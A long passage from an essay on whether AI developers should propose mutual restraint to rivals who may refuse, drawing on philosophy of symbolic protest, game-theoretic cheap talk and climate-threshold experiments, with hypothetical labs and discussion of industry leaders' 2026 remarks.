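Dogwood's refusal has lowered the chance that it is open only from 50% to 39%. Suppose Alder changes the terms to meet Dogwood's complaint, so that an open Dogwood would refuse only 30% of the time. If Dogwood refuses again, the chance that it is open falls to about 17%. Alder would learn almost nothing by resending the original letter, since an open Dogwood that disliked the terms would dislike them again. These figures are invented, but they show why the reply to an offer that addresses the objection is better evidence than repeated replies to the same offer.

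Alder also made its offer needlessly likely to fail by requiring all three rivals to accept. If each has a 30% chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance that all three accept is only 2.7%.

| Rivals who must accept | Chance that enough do |
|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% |
| At least two | 21.6% |
| At least one | 65.7% |

Real companies watch one another, so their answers would not be independent. A limit that binds two laboratories is also worth less than one that binds four. But Alder could offer to wait 20 days if one rival joins, 40 if two do, and 60 if all three do. Birch and Cedar could then still accept if Dogwood refused.

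Alder has tried enough, for now, once it has made a clear request that the people able to accept have refused or ignored, changed its terms in response to any reasons they gave, and offered a smaller agreement to whoever remains. It need not try every conceivable approach. If another letter would hardly raise the chance of agreement, even a small drawback is a good reason not to send it. After these attempts, Alder can truthfully say that its rivals will not agree. That does not settle whether it may keep racing, since the danger it adds to remains.

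The excuse is also temporary. Dogwood refused particular terms for particular reasons, and the duty to propose restraint returns when one of those reasons no longer holds, not merely because a few weeks have passed. If Dogwood said that nobody could detect cheating, the duty returns once there is a reliable method of inspection. If Dogwood refused because it was behind, the duty returns once it catches up. A serious accident might change Dogwood's answer if it had thought the danger was exaggerated. A new chief executive or a change in competition law might also change its answer.

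Alder won't always notice such changes, because companies rarely announce that they have become more willing to compromise. It should therefore ask again whenever it is about to rely on the old answer. If it justifies a larger training run planned for March by saying that its rivals would never stop, a refusal from the previous spring is poor support. Sending another letter would take far less time than the training run.

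Real companies sometimes announce that they would accept restraint. Until the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI might each have thought that the other would never accept a limit on capabilities. On 30 November the heads of both companies called for such limits, so each company now has good reason to write to the other and ask where the first threshold should be.

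## What a refused proposal expresses

If Anthropic proposes AI restraint to OpenAI, or Washington proposes it to Beijing, and the answer is no, the futility objection is that the proposal was pointless. This assumes that agreement is the only purpose a proposal could have. To test that assumption, suppose the proposal changes nobody's behavior. Real proposals usually have some effect, but setting those effects aside isolates expressive value, the worth an act has for what it stands for.

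### Protest without hope

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, Hill (1991) asked whether it makes sense to denounce an injustice when the people responsible will not listen, the protester runs a risk, and the wider effects may do as much harm as good. Some people admire such a protester and say that one cannot stand by silently. Others call her foolish and suspect that she mainly wants to be, or look, morally pure. The criticism is easy to explain, since the critics judge acts by their probable results, but the admiration is more puzzling.

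Hill argues that refusing to be associated with a wrong can in itself be a reason to protest. Suppose a woman learns that her golf club turns away Jewish applicants and that the committee will never change the rule. If she says nothing and keeps paying her subscription, she remains one of the members on whose behalf the committee turns them away. She can dissociate herself from the rule by objecting and resigning, even though her protest won't change it.

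Resigning dissociates her from the wrong only if she has some tie to it and breaks that tie. A stranger has no membership to give up, and a member who resigns publicly but still plays there every Saturday as a guest has done little to dissociate herself.

Protesters do not always want to dissociate themselves from what they oppose, even when they sound as if they do. An American anti-war group of the early 2000s called itself Not in Our Name. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Parry, finds only one sentence in the group's two core documents that uses the slogan to disown the war in this way, and interprets the rest differently. Similar caution applies to reading proposals of restraint as dissociation, since people normally make an offer because they want somebody to accept it.

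### Where a symbol gets its value

Standard decision theory values an act by the outcomes it might cause, weighted by their probabilities. In a 1991 lecture, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the philosopher Robert Nozick added that an act can also draw value from what it symbolises. He called this symbolic utility. In his later book *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick proposed choosing the act with the highest "decision-value", a weighted sum of three parts:

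decision-value = (*w*₁ × causal utility) + (*w*₂ × evidential utility) + (*w*₃ × symbolic utility),

where evidential utility reflects what the act is evidence of, and the *w*s are the weights.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 0, 5 and 2. Let *s* be the symbolic utility of restraint, with evidential utility left out and the other two parts each given a weight of 1. If its rival restrains itself, a developer gets 4 + *s* from restraint and 5 from racing. If its rival races, it gets *s* from restraint and 2 from racing. Restraint is therefore better whatever the rival does only if *s* is above 2. Now let *s* be the symbolic utility of *offering* restraint. If the rival refuses, the developer can still race, so it gets 2 + *s*, compared with 2 if it had made no offer, and any *s* above zero makes offering better. Symbolic utility is therefore a much better reason for offering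 to stop than for stopping alone, provided that the offer really has no drawbacks.

By the same calculation, it seems one should send an offer every morning. Nozick partly answers this when he considers why people don't perform a symbolic act all the time. One explanation is that the value of expressing an attitude depends on how recently one has expressed it. He gives compulsive hand-washing as an example of what can happen when it doesn't. On that view, a second identical letter sent soon after the first adds very little.

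Nozick also denied that symbolic utility falls in proportion to the probability of success. An act with a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal doesn't automatically have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, and it may not symbolise the goal at all. So an offer with a 1% chance of acceptance might express as much as one with a 40% chance, and the earlier weighing of benefits and drawbacks leaves that out. But if everybody knows that the offer is hopeless, it may no longer symbolise agreement, but only the proposer's wish to have asked.

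He also worried about people who cling to an act for what it symbolizes after learning that it fails or does harm. His examples, which many people would dispute, were minimum wage laws and some anti-drug measures. He advised looking for another symbol that is nearly as satisfying and less harmful. If a public letter would embarrass Beijing and harden its position, an American official could send a private one.

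None of this explains why anyone *should* care about symbols. Adams (1997) approached that question in *Symbolic Value* through an incident involving Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who opposed Hitler. On 17 June 1940 Bonhoeffer was at an outdoor café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers sang and saluted. Bonhoeffer saluted too and whispered to Bethge to raise his arm, saying they would now have to run risks for very different things. He was turning from public protest to secret conspiracy, and the regime later executed him for his part in a plot to kill Hitler.

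Adams admires Bonhoeffer but would like his life story better without the salute. Refusing would probably have achieved nothing, yet most people would have admired it. Adams's explanation is that being a good person is largely a matter of being *for* good things and against bad ones, and that symbols let people take sides on matters they cannot affect. Friends who send flowers to a hospital patient can't do much about his illness, but they can be for him, and if the flowers cheer him up, it is because he is glad his friends are for him. Adams adds that someone who suppresses every outward sign of opposition may begin to wonder whether he is really opposed. An executive who has favoured a joint slowdown for years but never mentioned it to a rival might likewise wonder whether he really favours it.

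But this argument is most convincing for people who are helpless. Adams thinks that when someone has a realistic chance of preventing serious harm, doing so should usually matter more to him than a purely symbolic act. If Bonhoeffer could have ensured the regime's overthrow by posing as a Nazi, refusing to salute would have been irresponsible. The head of a leading AI laboratory cannot make his rivals stop, but he is not helpless, since he can delay a training run or move staff to safety work. Adams warns against substituting symbolic acts for the good one can do, and an executive has more opportunity than most people to make that mistake.

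### Resistance that is bound to fail

Philosophers of self-defence have long debated a similar puzzle. Many accept a success condition, which permits a victim to harm an attacker only if doing so has a reasonable chance of averting the attack. It follows that a woman who knows she cannot stop a rapist may not even scratch his face, which hardly anyone believes. *Against the Odds* (Blog of the APA, 2024) raises the same difficulty about war. A small, peaceful country may be unwise to resist a much stronger invader, but it is hard to see why resisting would be immoral.

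Daniel Statman offered the best-known solution in 2008. As *Futile Resistance as Protest* (Flanigan 2023) explains it, Statman thinks that the attacker threatens the victim's body and also, by treating her as an object to use, her honour. She can protect her honour by resisting even if she fails to protect her body, so her resistance meets the success condition. Jeff McMahan prefers to say that she defends her dignity, and Helen Frowe says that she defends her moral standing.

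This resembles Hill's argument about protest, since on both accounts an apparently futile act achieves something. It could also be adapted to AI. On such a view, a person who speaks out against a race she cannot stop affirms that neither she nor anyone else is merely an acceptable loss.

Flanigan thinks the solution fails. If honour is something people can lose, then a victim who had already lost hers would have nothing to defend and no right to resist. Dignity is usually thought to be something people can't lose, so it is unclear why they may use violence to protect it. Proportion is also a problem. A minor affront to the victim cannot justify breaking the attacker's arm, but a serious one would make every ordinary assault more serious too. Suppose death scores 100, a non-lethal assault 60 and the accompanying affront 40. On Frowe's view, a victim whose only choices were to kill the attacker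 or do nothing could then kill him over the assault, because 60 + 40 = 100. *Honorable Survivors* reports a related complaint by Joseph Bowen, that appeals to honour permit too much harm.

Flanigan's own view is that the victim is protesting, not defending anything. By protesting he means expressing her rejection of the wrong, which sometimes only a kick or a punch can do adequately. She is justified because her response fits the wrong.

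If either account is right, an act that will fail can still be worth enough to justify hurting somebody. A letter to a rival hurts nobody, so it needs much less justification. But the debate is about what a victim may do, so it gives only limited support to a *duty* to propose restraint. Someone can think the woman may scratch her attacker without thinking it would be wrong for her to keep still.

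The victim is also resisting what someone else does to her. Members of the public who protest against the AI race are in that position, but the companies are not. A man beating a stranger with two others might offer to stop if they do, then carry on when they refuse. He would have expressed some opposition to the beating, but not in the way the stranger would by hitting back. The comparison is unfair to a company that believes the public would be in more danger if it stopped, but the victim's reasons for protesting still don't apply to that company.

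### Two people who say the same thing

Suppose Birch, Cedar and Dogwood have all refused Alder's offer of a 60-day wait. An engineer at Alder resigns and writes in a public statement that nobody can yet control what the industry is building and that every company should agree to slow down. A week later, Alder's chief executive publishes the same statement, word for word. Alder then begins its large training run in March, as planned.

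*Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy* distinguishes not taking part in something from protesting against it. A young man who secretly evades the draft avoids taking part in a war he thinks evil, but he doesn't protest against it, because protest is political and needs an audience. The engineer has stopped taking part and has also protested by explaining why in public. If she had left quietly, she would have done only the first. The chief executive has only protested, and dissociation depends mostly on not taking part.

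Her break with Alder may be incomplete. Her code is still in its models, and she will profit from any shares she has kept if Alder wins the race. She also may not have done the most good. If she worked on alignment, Alder's next model may be more dangerous without her, which is the sort of loss that worries Alexander. Adams allows for this too, saying that a symbolic act can lose its value when its consequences do too much harm to the concerns it is meant to express. So she may have dissociated herself more fully than the chief executive and still have made the worse choice.

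The chief executive can dissociate himself from his rivals' refusal, because he can truthfully say that Alder would have waited and the others would not. But he ordered the training run, so he cannot dissociate himself from that. The golfer who resigns and then comes back as a guest has a similar problem, but the chief executive is more like the chairman of the committee.

He might reply that he is staying in the race to make it safer. *Whitey's Olympics* (2002) summarises the philosopher Howard McGary's view that people are not morally liable for failing to dissociate themselves from a faulty practice if staying is part of a reasonable strategy to prevent or reduce harm. A spy who collaborates with a tyranny to protect his cover is one example, and Bonhoeffer, who took a job in German military intelligence as part of the conspiracy, seems to be another. A laboratory that races so that a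 careful company will be ahead at the end, as in Alexander's Plan C, could claim the same exemption.

The claim depends on the strategy being reasonable, which Mowshowitz and Buterin both doubt. Even if they are wrong, McGary's exemption only excuses the chief executive for not dissociating himself and doesn't show that he has. His case is also the opposite of Bonhoeffer's. Bonhoeffer saluted in public and worked against the regime in secret, while the chief executive opposes the race in public and spends his working day competing in it. Anyone who knew all the facts would judge both men mainly by their work.

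### Respect for the people at risk

A company that cannot dissociate itself from a danger can still acknowledge the people it endangers. Suppose three factories pollute a river, and the water would stay unsafe if only one of them stopped. One owner offers to close his outflow if the others close theirs. They refuse, and he tells the village downstream about the offer and the refusal. This doesn't make the water any cleaner, but he has admitted that he is part of the cause and told the villagers what would make him stop. If he had kept quiet, he would have been treating their danger as something he didn't have to explain to them.

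The villagers would presumably then ask what he is doing in the meantime. If he could fit a cheap filter and hasn't, his letter will seem more insulting than respectful. Alder's equivalent of the filter might be outside evaluators, a frank account of the risks its own models pose, or a slower schedule than it would otherwise choose. The offer can hardly express respect unless Alder also takes such measures.

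Dogwood may be more likely to accept a confidential proposal, but the public learns nothing from it until Alder reveals it. Alder could write privately first and publish its terms if Dogwood refuses, though Dogwood would then have reason to be more guarded next time.

### Williams on moral self-indulgence

Bernard Williams's 1976 essay *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* is the best treatment of the suspicion that hopeless protesters only want to feel pure. Williams asks what is wrong with a person who cares too much about his own virtue. Two people may help a friend in exactly the same way, one thinking about what the friend needs and the other about how generous he himself is being. The second man's concern has turned from his friend to himself. Williams did not think that everyone who refuses to do something bad for the sake of a good result is self-indulgent in this way. The charge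 is fair only if thoughts about his own virtue are what move the person to refuse.

One way to apply this to a proposer is to ask how he would feel if a rival made the same offer first, on better terms. If he is worried about the danger, he will be relieved and accept. If he is indulging himself, he will be a little annoyed to have missed his chance. (Whether he also gains in reputation is a different matter, since a person can be self-indulgent with no audience at all.)

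Adams discusses a similar charge, that people who insist on keeping their hands clean are selfish. He concedes that it would be selfish to *always* put what one's life expresses ahead of its consequences. But he points out that others reasonably care what a person is for and against, because it affects whom they can have as friends and allies, so what a person stands for is not just his own business.

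That seems right, but Williams's point is still a problem for anyone who bases the whole case for a proposal on its expressive value. If a chief executive proposes restraint *in order to* express concern for the public, his attention is on what he is expressing. His proposal expresses that concern only if he wants the agreement, or would at least be glad of it. So a proposal mostly gets its expressive value from being a sincere attempt to achieve something else, and that value is a poor sole reason for making the proposal.

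### Whether anyone can owe a symbol

Abma (2024) argues in *Symbolic value and the limits of good‐for theory* that some things are good without being good *for* anybody. The argument rests on symbolic acts, which seem valuable even when they benefit no one and disadvantage the person who performs them. If Abma is right, a refused proposal can have value. But if the proposal is good for nobody, it is unclear who could complain if it were never made, which makes a duty to propose harder to establish.

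Apologies suggest that people do owe one another symbolic acts, at least when they have done something that calls for one. A driver who has broken a cyclist's leg can't mend it by apologizing, and the cyclist may take no comfort from the apology, but she is still entitled to one, and he wrongs her again if he refuses. A company that exposes the public to a danger owes them some acknowledgement for the same reason. A government that neither trains models nor supplies the chips for them does not owe this, although it would be good if it spoke up. An apology means little while the person making it is still causing the harm, and the same limit applies to a company's acknowledgement.

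A harder worry to answer is that expressive value makes a proposal permissible, or even admirable, without making it a duty. Adams does not say that Bonhoeffer ought to have refused to salute. He doubts that there is any general rule about how to be for the good in a hopeless situation, and thinks it is more a matter of vocation. *Précis of Finite and Infinite Goods* (Adams 2002) outlines his wider theory, in which moral obligations are the commands of a good and loving God. So an act can be excellent without being obligatory. Most people who don't believe in God will accept that too, though they will want another account of obligation.

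A company could also express concern for the public by paying for safety research, publishing reports of its accidents or testifying in favour of a law it would dislike. It is unclear why it should have to make a proposal instead.

A company that cites its rivals as its excuse for racing has a reason to propose restraint even if they will refuse, because the excuse implies that it would slow down if its rivals did too. Making the proposal shows, at least in part, that the company meant this. Funding research, however generously, does not show this. A company that repeats the excuse for years without ever asking its rivals to slow down treats the public as people who will accept any explanation.

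Expressive value by itself supports a duty for developers that add to the danger and blame their rivals for it. They should tell those rivals, and eventually the public, on what terms they would stop. The duty doesn't depend on the odds of acceptance, but it is weak. One clear statement satisfies it until the circumstances or the developer's terms change, and a serious risk of harm from speaking would outweigh it. It may be good for anyone else to make a proposal that changes nothing, but a duty to do so would need other grounds.

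## How a refused proposal can change what others expect

A developer deciding whether to race has to guess what its rivals will do. A refused proposal can change those guesses, and so do some practical good beyond what it expresses. The change may come months later, and it may happen at a company other than the one that refused.

Suppose Alder had published its offer to wait 60 days, and Birch, Cedar and Dogwood had all turned it down. Birch may have assumed Alder only wanted to win, but it would now have some evidence that Alder was willing to accept a limit. Cedar and Dogwood would have the same evidence, and because the offer was public, each company would know that the others had seen it. Game theorists call this common knowledge: everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

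Correctly guessing a rival's wishes may not be enough to prevent a race. Birch might rightly believe that Cedar would like to slow down if Birch did. But if Birch thinks Cedar doesn't know that Birch feels the same way, it will expect Cedar to race, and will race too. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* asks executives to sign partly for this reason, since signing would make it harder for them to say that coordination will never happen. One reply to the post adds that people dislike seriously discussing what they would do in situations they think unlikely, which makes those situations even less likely.

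The offer also gives outsiders a standard for judging the other companies. A legislator who wants a compulsory delay can start from 60 days, and a journalist can ask Dogwood why it objects to a wait that Alder would accept. If Alder had only said that everyone should be more careful, Dogwood could have agreed without changing what it was doing.

Once people ask why Dogwood refused, it has to give a reason. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) treat the need to explain as evidence that a norm exists, meaning a shared standard of how one ought to behave. The United States kept using land mines in South Korea but explained why it felt compelled to, which it would not have needed to do if nobody had thought using them was wrong. Giving a reason can also make later refusals awkward, as it would if Dogwood said it refused because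 nobody could detect cheating and somebody then found a way to detect it.

Publicity can also make things worse. If all three rivals refuse in public, their unwillingness becomes common knowledge too, and a company that had privately hoped for an agreement may give up. Dogwood may also find it harder to change its mind after defending its refusal to its investors.

### People who wait for somebody else to speak

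In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes "preference falsification", in which people publicly go along with something they privately dislike because they fear the consequences of dissent. Each person's silence makes dissent look rarer and more dangerous to everyone else. Kuran used the idea to explain why the collapse of communist governments in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents.

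The same thing could happen in an industry. Suppose eight research directors at different laboratories would all welcome a joint limit, but the first will say so only after one other person has, the second only after two others have, and so on up to the eighth. Nobody speaks, so an outsider concludes that nobody wants a limit. Then the head of another laboratory proposes one, and her rivals reject it. The first director now speaks up. Two people have then spoken, so the second director joins them, and eventually all eight have spoken.

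Now suppose that the most willing director will speak in favor of restraint only after two others have, instead of one. The same proposal then gains no support. The two industries looked identical beforehand, so the proposer could not have known which one she was in. Silence after a refused proposal is therefore weak evidence that nobody else agrees with it. It is also hard to justify a confident forecast that a proposal will change nothing, or that it will lead many others to join.

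A joint letter avoids part of the problem because nobody has to go first. The 1,134 employees who pressed their laboratories in July did so together, two months before Amodei's first essay.

But many people are silent because they have nothing to add, or because they disagree. When Gao and Gong argued in Hong Kong against a general slowdown, nothing they said suggested that they privately wanted one. People can also falsify their preferences by hiding their opposition to a limit. In a company where everyone is supposed to worry about safety, an engineer who thinks the worry is overblown may keep that to himself, and outsiders will then overestimate how much support a limit would have.

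### How a standard spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. During *emergence*, a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. If enough governments accept it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a *cascade* begins, in which other governments adopt the standard largely because their peers have. They want to fit in, look legitimate and think well of themselves. The last stage is *internalisation*, when people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as most people have with women's right to vote.

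Their figures for women's suffrage show how much the process can speed up. Twenty countries gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some with no domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were first, and more powerful countries such as Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

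On this account, a refusal during the emergence stage is normal. Suffragists were refused for decades, and a forecast based on those refusals would have missed the spread of women's suffrage after 1930. But Finnemore and Sikkink also say that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point, and people remember the successful ones. Proposals to limit AI also face strong competing views, such as the view that a country must lead in AI, or Gao's view that development is paramount.

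The timescale is a more serious problem, since Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of agents could be six to twelve months away. But some norms have spread faster than suffrage did. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China opposed both, and she argues that their opposition helped the norms spread. Smaller states saw a chance to lead, and campaigners praised the states that volunteered instead of shaming the reluctant ones.

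That is encouraging for anyone whose proposal a great power has rejected. But dozens of countries had mines to give up, so a treaty without the great powers still removed a lot of mines. Only a few countries have companies that can build the most capable AI models, and a norm that spread everywhere except the United States and China would restrain hardly any of those companies. The mine ban has also suffered because Russia never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Smaller countries could still make an AI limit more attractive, for instance by refusing to buy models from companies that ignore it.

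### Why a promise of restraint proves so little

An offer can change what rivals expect only if they believe it, and the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in games of this kind they have no reason to believe it. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, Alder is better off if Birch restrains itself, whether Alder races (3 rather than 2) or holds back (4 rather than 0). Alder will therefore promise restraint whatever it plans to do, so Birch learns nothing from the promise.

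Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a message self-committing if the speaker does best by keeping to it once the listener believes it. Alder's promise is self-committing, because if Birch believes it and holds back, Alder gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. They call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Alder's promise is not self-signalling, because Alder would want Birch to believe it even if Alder planned to race.

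Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. One reason is that Alder has little to gain from lying if it expects Birch to trust it. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch will restrain itself, and that a promise would raise this to 80%. Restraint would then be worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to Alder and racing 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, so Alder should make the promise and keep it. If the promise would raise the chance only to 65%, restraint would be worth 2.6 and racing 2.65. Alder should then promise restraint and race anyway, because racing without the promise would be worth only 2.6. Whether Alder keeps its word may therefore depend on whether it expects Birch to believe it.

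Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Aumann's claim on students in Barcelona, who earned about $10 each. In one version of his game, the cooperative move was worth making only if the other player was more than two-thirds likely to make it, the same threshold as in the assurance game here. Without messages, players made the cooperative move 40% of the time, and both players in a pair made it 21% of the time. Charness then had one player in each pair send the other a note announcing her move before either chose. Of 120 notes, 112 announced the cooperative move, and both players made it in 100 of those 112 pairs.

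That success depended on whether the sender wrote the note before choosing her move, and on which game was played. When she had to choose her move first, and the other player knew it, a cooperative note was followed by a cooperative move only 52% of the time across all the versions Charness tried. He couldn't statistically distinguish those results from play without notes. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, yet 90% of all moves were defections.

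An experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, gave Aumann more support. Both players sent messages at the same time, and according to Charness they announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. So talk seems to help in an assurance game, though how much varies widely, and to have almost no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

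Students playing for small sums may behave differently from chief executives, and breaking a promise to an anonymous stranger has few consequences. Still, the order of events matters in a similar way here. Birch has more reason to believe Alder's offer if Alder makes it while it can still postpone its March training run than if the run has already started.

Competition law is also based on the assumption that such talk can work. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." By Aumann's reasoning this should be harmless, since each firm wants the other to cut output regardless of its own plans. But the law discourages competitors from talking about prices in this way, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense mostly support the law.

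### What makes an offer informative

Birch should learn less from an offer if many companies that intend to race would make the same one. Suppose Birch first thinks there is a 60% chance that Alder would keep to a joint limit, and that any company that would keep to the limit is certain to offer it. The table shows Birch's estimate after it receives Alder's offer.

| Chance that a company intending to race would make the same offer | Birch's new estimate that Alder would keep to the limit |
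|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 88% |

In the top row, the offer provides no evidence, as in Aumann's case. Birch's estimate passes two-thirds, the point at which restraint becomes the better choice, only if the chance of an insincere offer is below 75%. An offer can therefore work even if some companies would fake it, as long as it deters enough others from doing so.

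A refused proposal can still be evidence that a company is willing to hold back, provided that making it is harder on a company that means to race. A full-page advertisement costs both kinds of company the same, so it doesn't help rivals tell them apart. A six-week delay to a training run is more informative because it hurts a company that is desperate to be first more than one that would be happy to wait. Inspection works in a similar way, because a company that plans to cheat has the most to fear from inspectors. Offering to let the rival's chosen experts look at the training schedule is therefore more informative than asking for trust, even if the rival declines to send anybody.

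Alder could also offer terms that bind it only if Birch accepts the same ones. Suppose each company deposits with a third party a sum worth 3 on the same scale as the payoffs, and forfeits it if it races after both have signed. Racing is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 if the other company restrains itself, and 2 − 3 = −1 if the other races. Restraint is worth 4 and 0 in those cases, so it is better in both. The deposit would work even in the prisoner's dilemma, because it cuts the 5 for winning alone to 2. If Birch refuses to sign, Alder gets its money back, but Birch and everyone else have learned that Alder was ready to put the money down, an offer that a company planning to race after signing would not have made.

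Real arrangements of this sort would be harder. Two companies that wanted to slow down together and fine each other for breaking the agreement would first need advice on competition law. Nobody could hold a deposit for the US and Chinese governments, though each could make some benefit, such as market access, depend on the other's compliance.

### Promises when nobody knows where the danger starts

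Unlike ordinary trade deals, limits on AI are supposed to prevent a catastrophe, which gives everyone an extra reason to keep their promises. Whether that reason is strong enough to hold them to their word may depend on how well they know where the catastrophe begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game without being told it was about the climate.

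The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1, and could keep whatever she didn't spend. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15, but each had also received a separate €20, so nobody ended up in debt. Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of her own. Everybody saw all the proposals and pledges, none of which was binding.

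Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions with ten groups each. In the simplest, the danger point was 150 chips and the loss was exactly €15. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the last, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel settled the uncertain numbers at the end.

| | Average proposed group total | Average pledge per player | Average actual group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
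|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger point and loss known | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the danger point uncertain | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the players knew the danger point, 98% of them gave at least what they had pledged. Each of the two failures was due to a single player who gave far less than she had pledged. When the players didn't know the danger point, they proposed and pledged more but gave about half of what they had pledged. 82% of players gave less than they had pledged when only the danger point was uncertain, and 75% did when both were.

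When the danger point is known to be 150, each player's fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6 in total (€1 for the cheap chips and €5 for the rest). If the other nine have given their shares, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15.75, so she is better off keeping her pledge. When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, and she also gets a €0.05 return, but most of the chips she needs to add cost €1 each. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the group, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises are hard to believe.

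The change from one game to the other can be quite sudden. Barrett and Dannenberg reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that groups succeed when uncertainty about the danger point is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, an uncertainty range of 15 chips instead of 100 would put the players below that level, because each chip would then cut the chance of disaster by nearly 7 percentage points, and an expensive chip would be worth €1.05 to the person who bought it.

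AI mostly resembles the version of the game in which the players didn't know the danger point. Amodei, Altman and Brockman have not said where the first capability limit should be, and Xue Lan doubts that a company can always tell in advance when a model will cross a line. If the comparison holds, laboratories will make generous promises and then fall well short of them. AI is harder in one respect, because a laboratory that breaks its promise could win a race by doing so, which a player who kept her chips in Magdeburg could not.

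The size of the loss also matters. If the students had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15, each expensive chip would have been worth its cost even with the wide range. An executive who believes that an uncontrolled AI would kill him and everyone he knows may therefore have reason to hold back without knowing exactly where the danger starts. One who regards the catastrophe as remote, or as somebody else's problem, will behave like most of the students.

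When the danger point was uncertain, more than a third of the students gave exactly ten chips, which was all of their cheap ones and none of their expensive ones, and nearly a third gave nothing. Even if all ten members of a group had given their cheap chips, the pool would have held only 100, and disaster would still have been certain. Hotlines and exchanges of best practice are like the cheap chips because they require little sacrifice. They may reduce the danger more gradually than chips did in the game, but a series of such agreements doesn't show that anyone is willing to make a larger sacrifice.

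Agreeing on a limit does not ensure that countries will keep to it. Climate negotiators adopted a limit of 2°C, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries' pledges still virtually guaranteed that they would exceed it. When people choose a limit for convenience, there is no built-in penalty for crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest adding one, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Every country then wanted to join as long as the others did. For AI, this favours proposals that include a penalty over those that rely on fear of the catastrophe.

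### What Hassabis said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Amodei, also at Davos, said he too would prefer a slower pace, but that an agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down" would be very hard to enforce.

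Advocates of AI safety applauded Hassabis for his answer. The journalist Robert Wright, whose newsletter is quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), said it was pretty easy to give, since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. In the terms of the earlier table, an executive who intended to race would have been almost as likely to give the same answer, so Hassabis's rivals should have raised their estimates very little. The answer included no date or terms and was not addressed to anyone who could accept it.

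Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. The same can be true in an assurance game. If Hassabis meant what he said, he would rather pause with everybody than race while they pause. That puts him in an assurance game, and a believable promise from a rival could be enough to get him to pause.

Hassabis's answer did give other people something to hold him to. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that there is "not much daylight" between remarks like his and the call for a ban, and urges employees to press their leaders to sign the statement. In July he published something more definite, a plan for an American-led watchdog. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he had spent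 months quietly briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. Talking directly to the other heads is much closer to making a proposal than answering a question on a stage is.

Amodei has yet to answer Scott Alexander's question about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone, so his rivals have to guess his view. A "yes" would be easy to say without meaning it, as it was for Hassabis, though Amodei would find it awkward to go back on. His rivals would learn more from a "no", because an executive who wanted them to slow down would be unlikely to say it unless he believed it. It would also lower their hopes of an agreement on a full pause, and perhaps direct their attention to the limits he does favour.

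### Whether rivals have followed

Amodei says that companies influence one another through recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He claims that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says the effect is stronger for a leading company but still exists for others.

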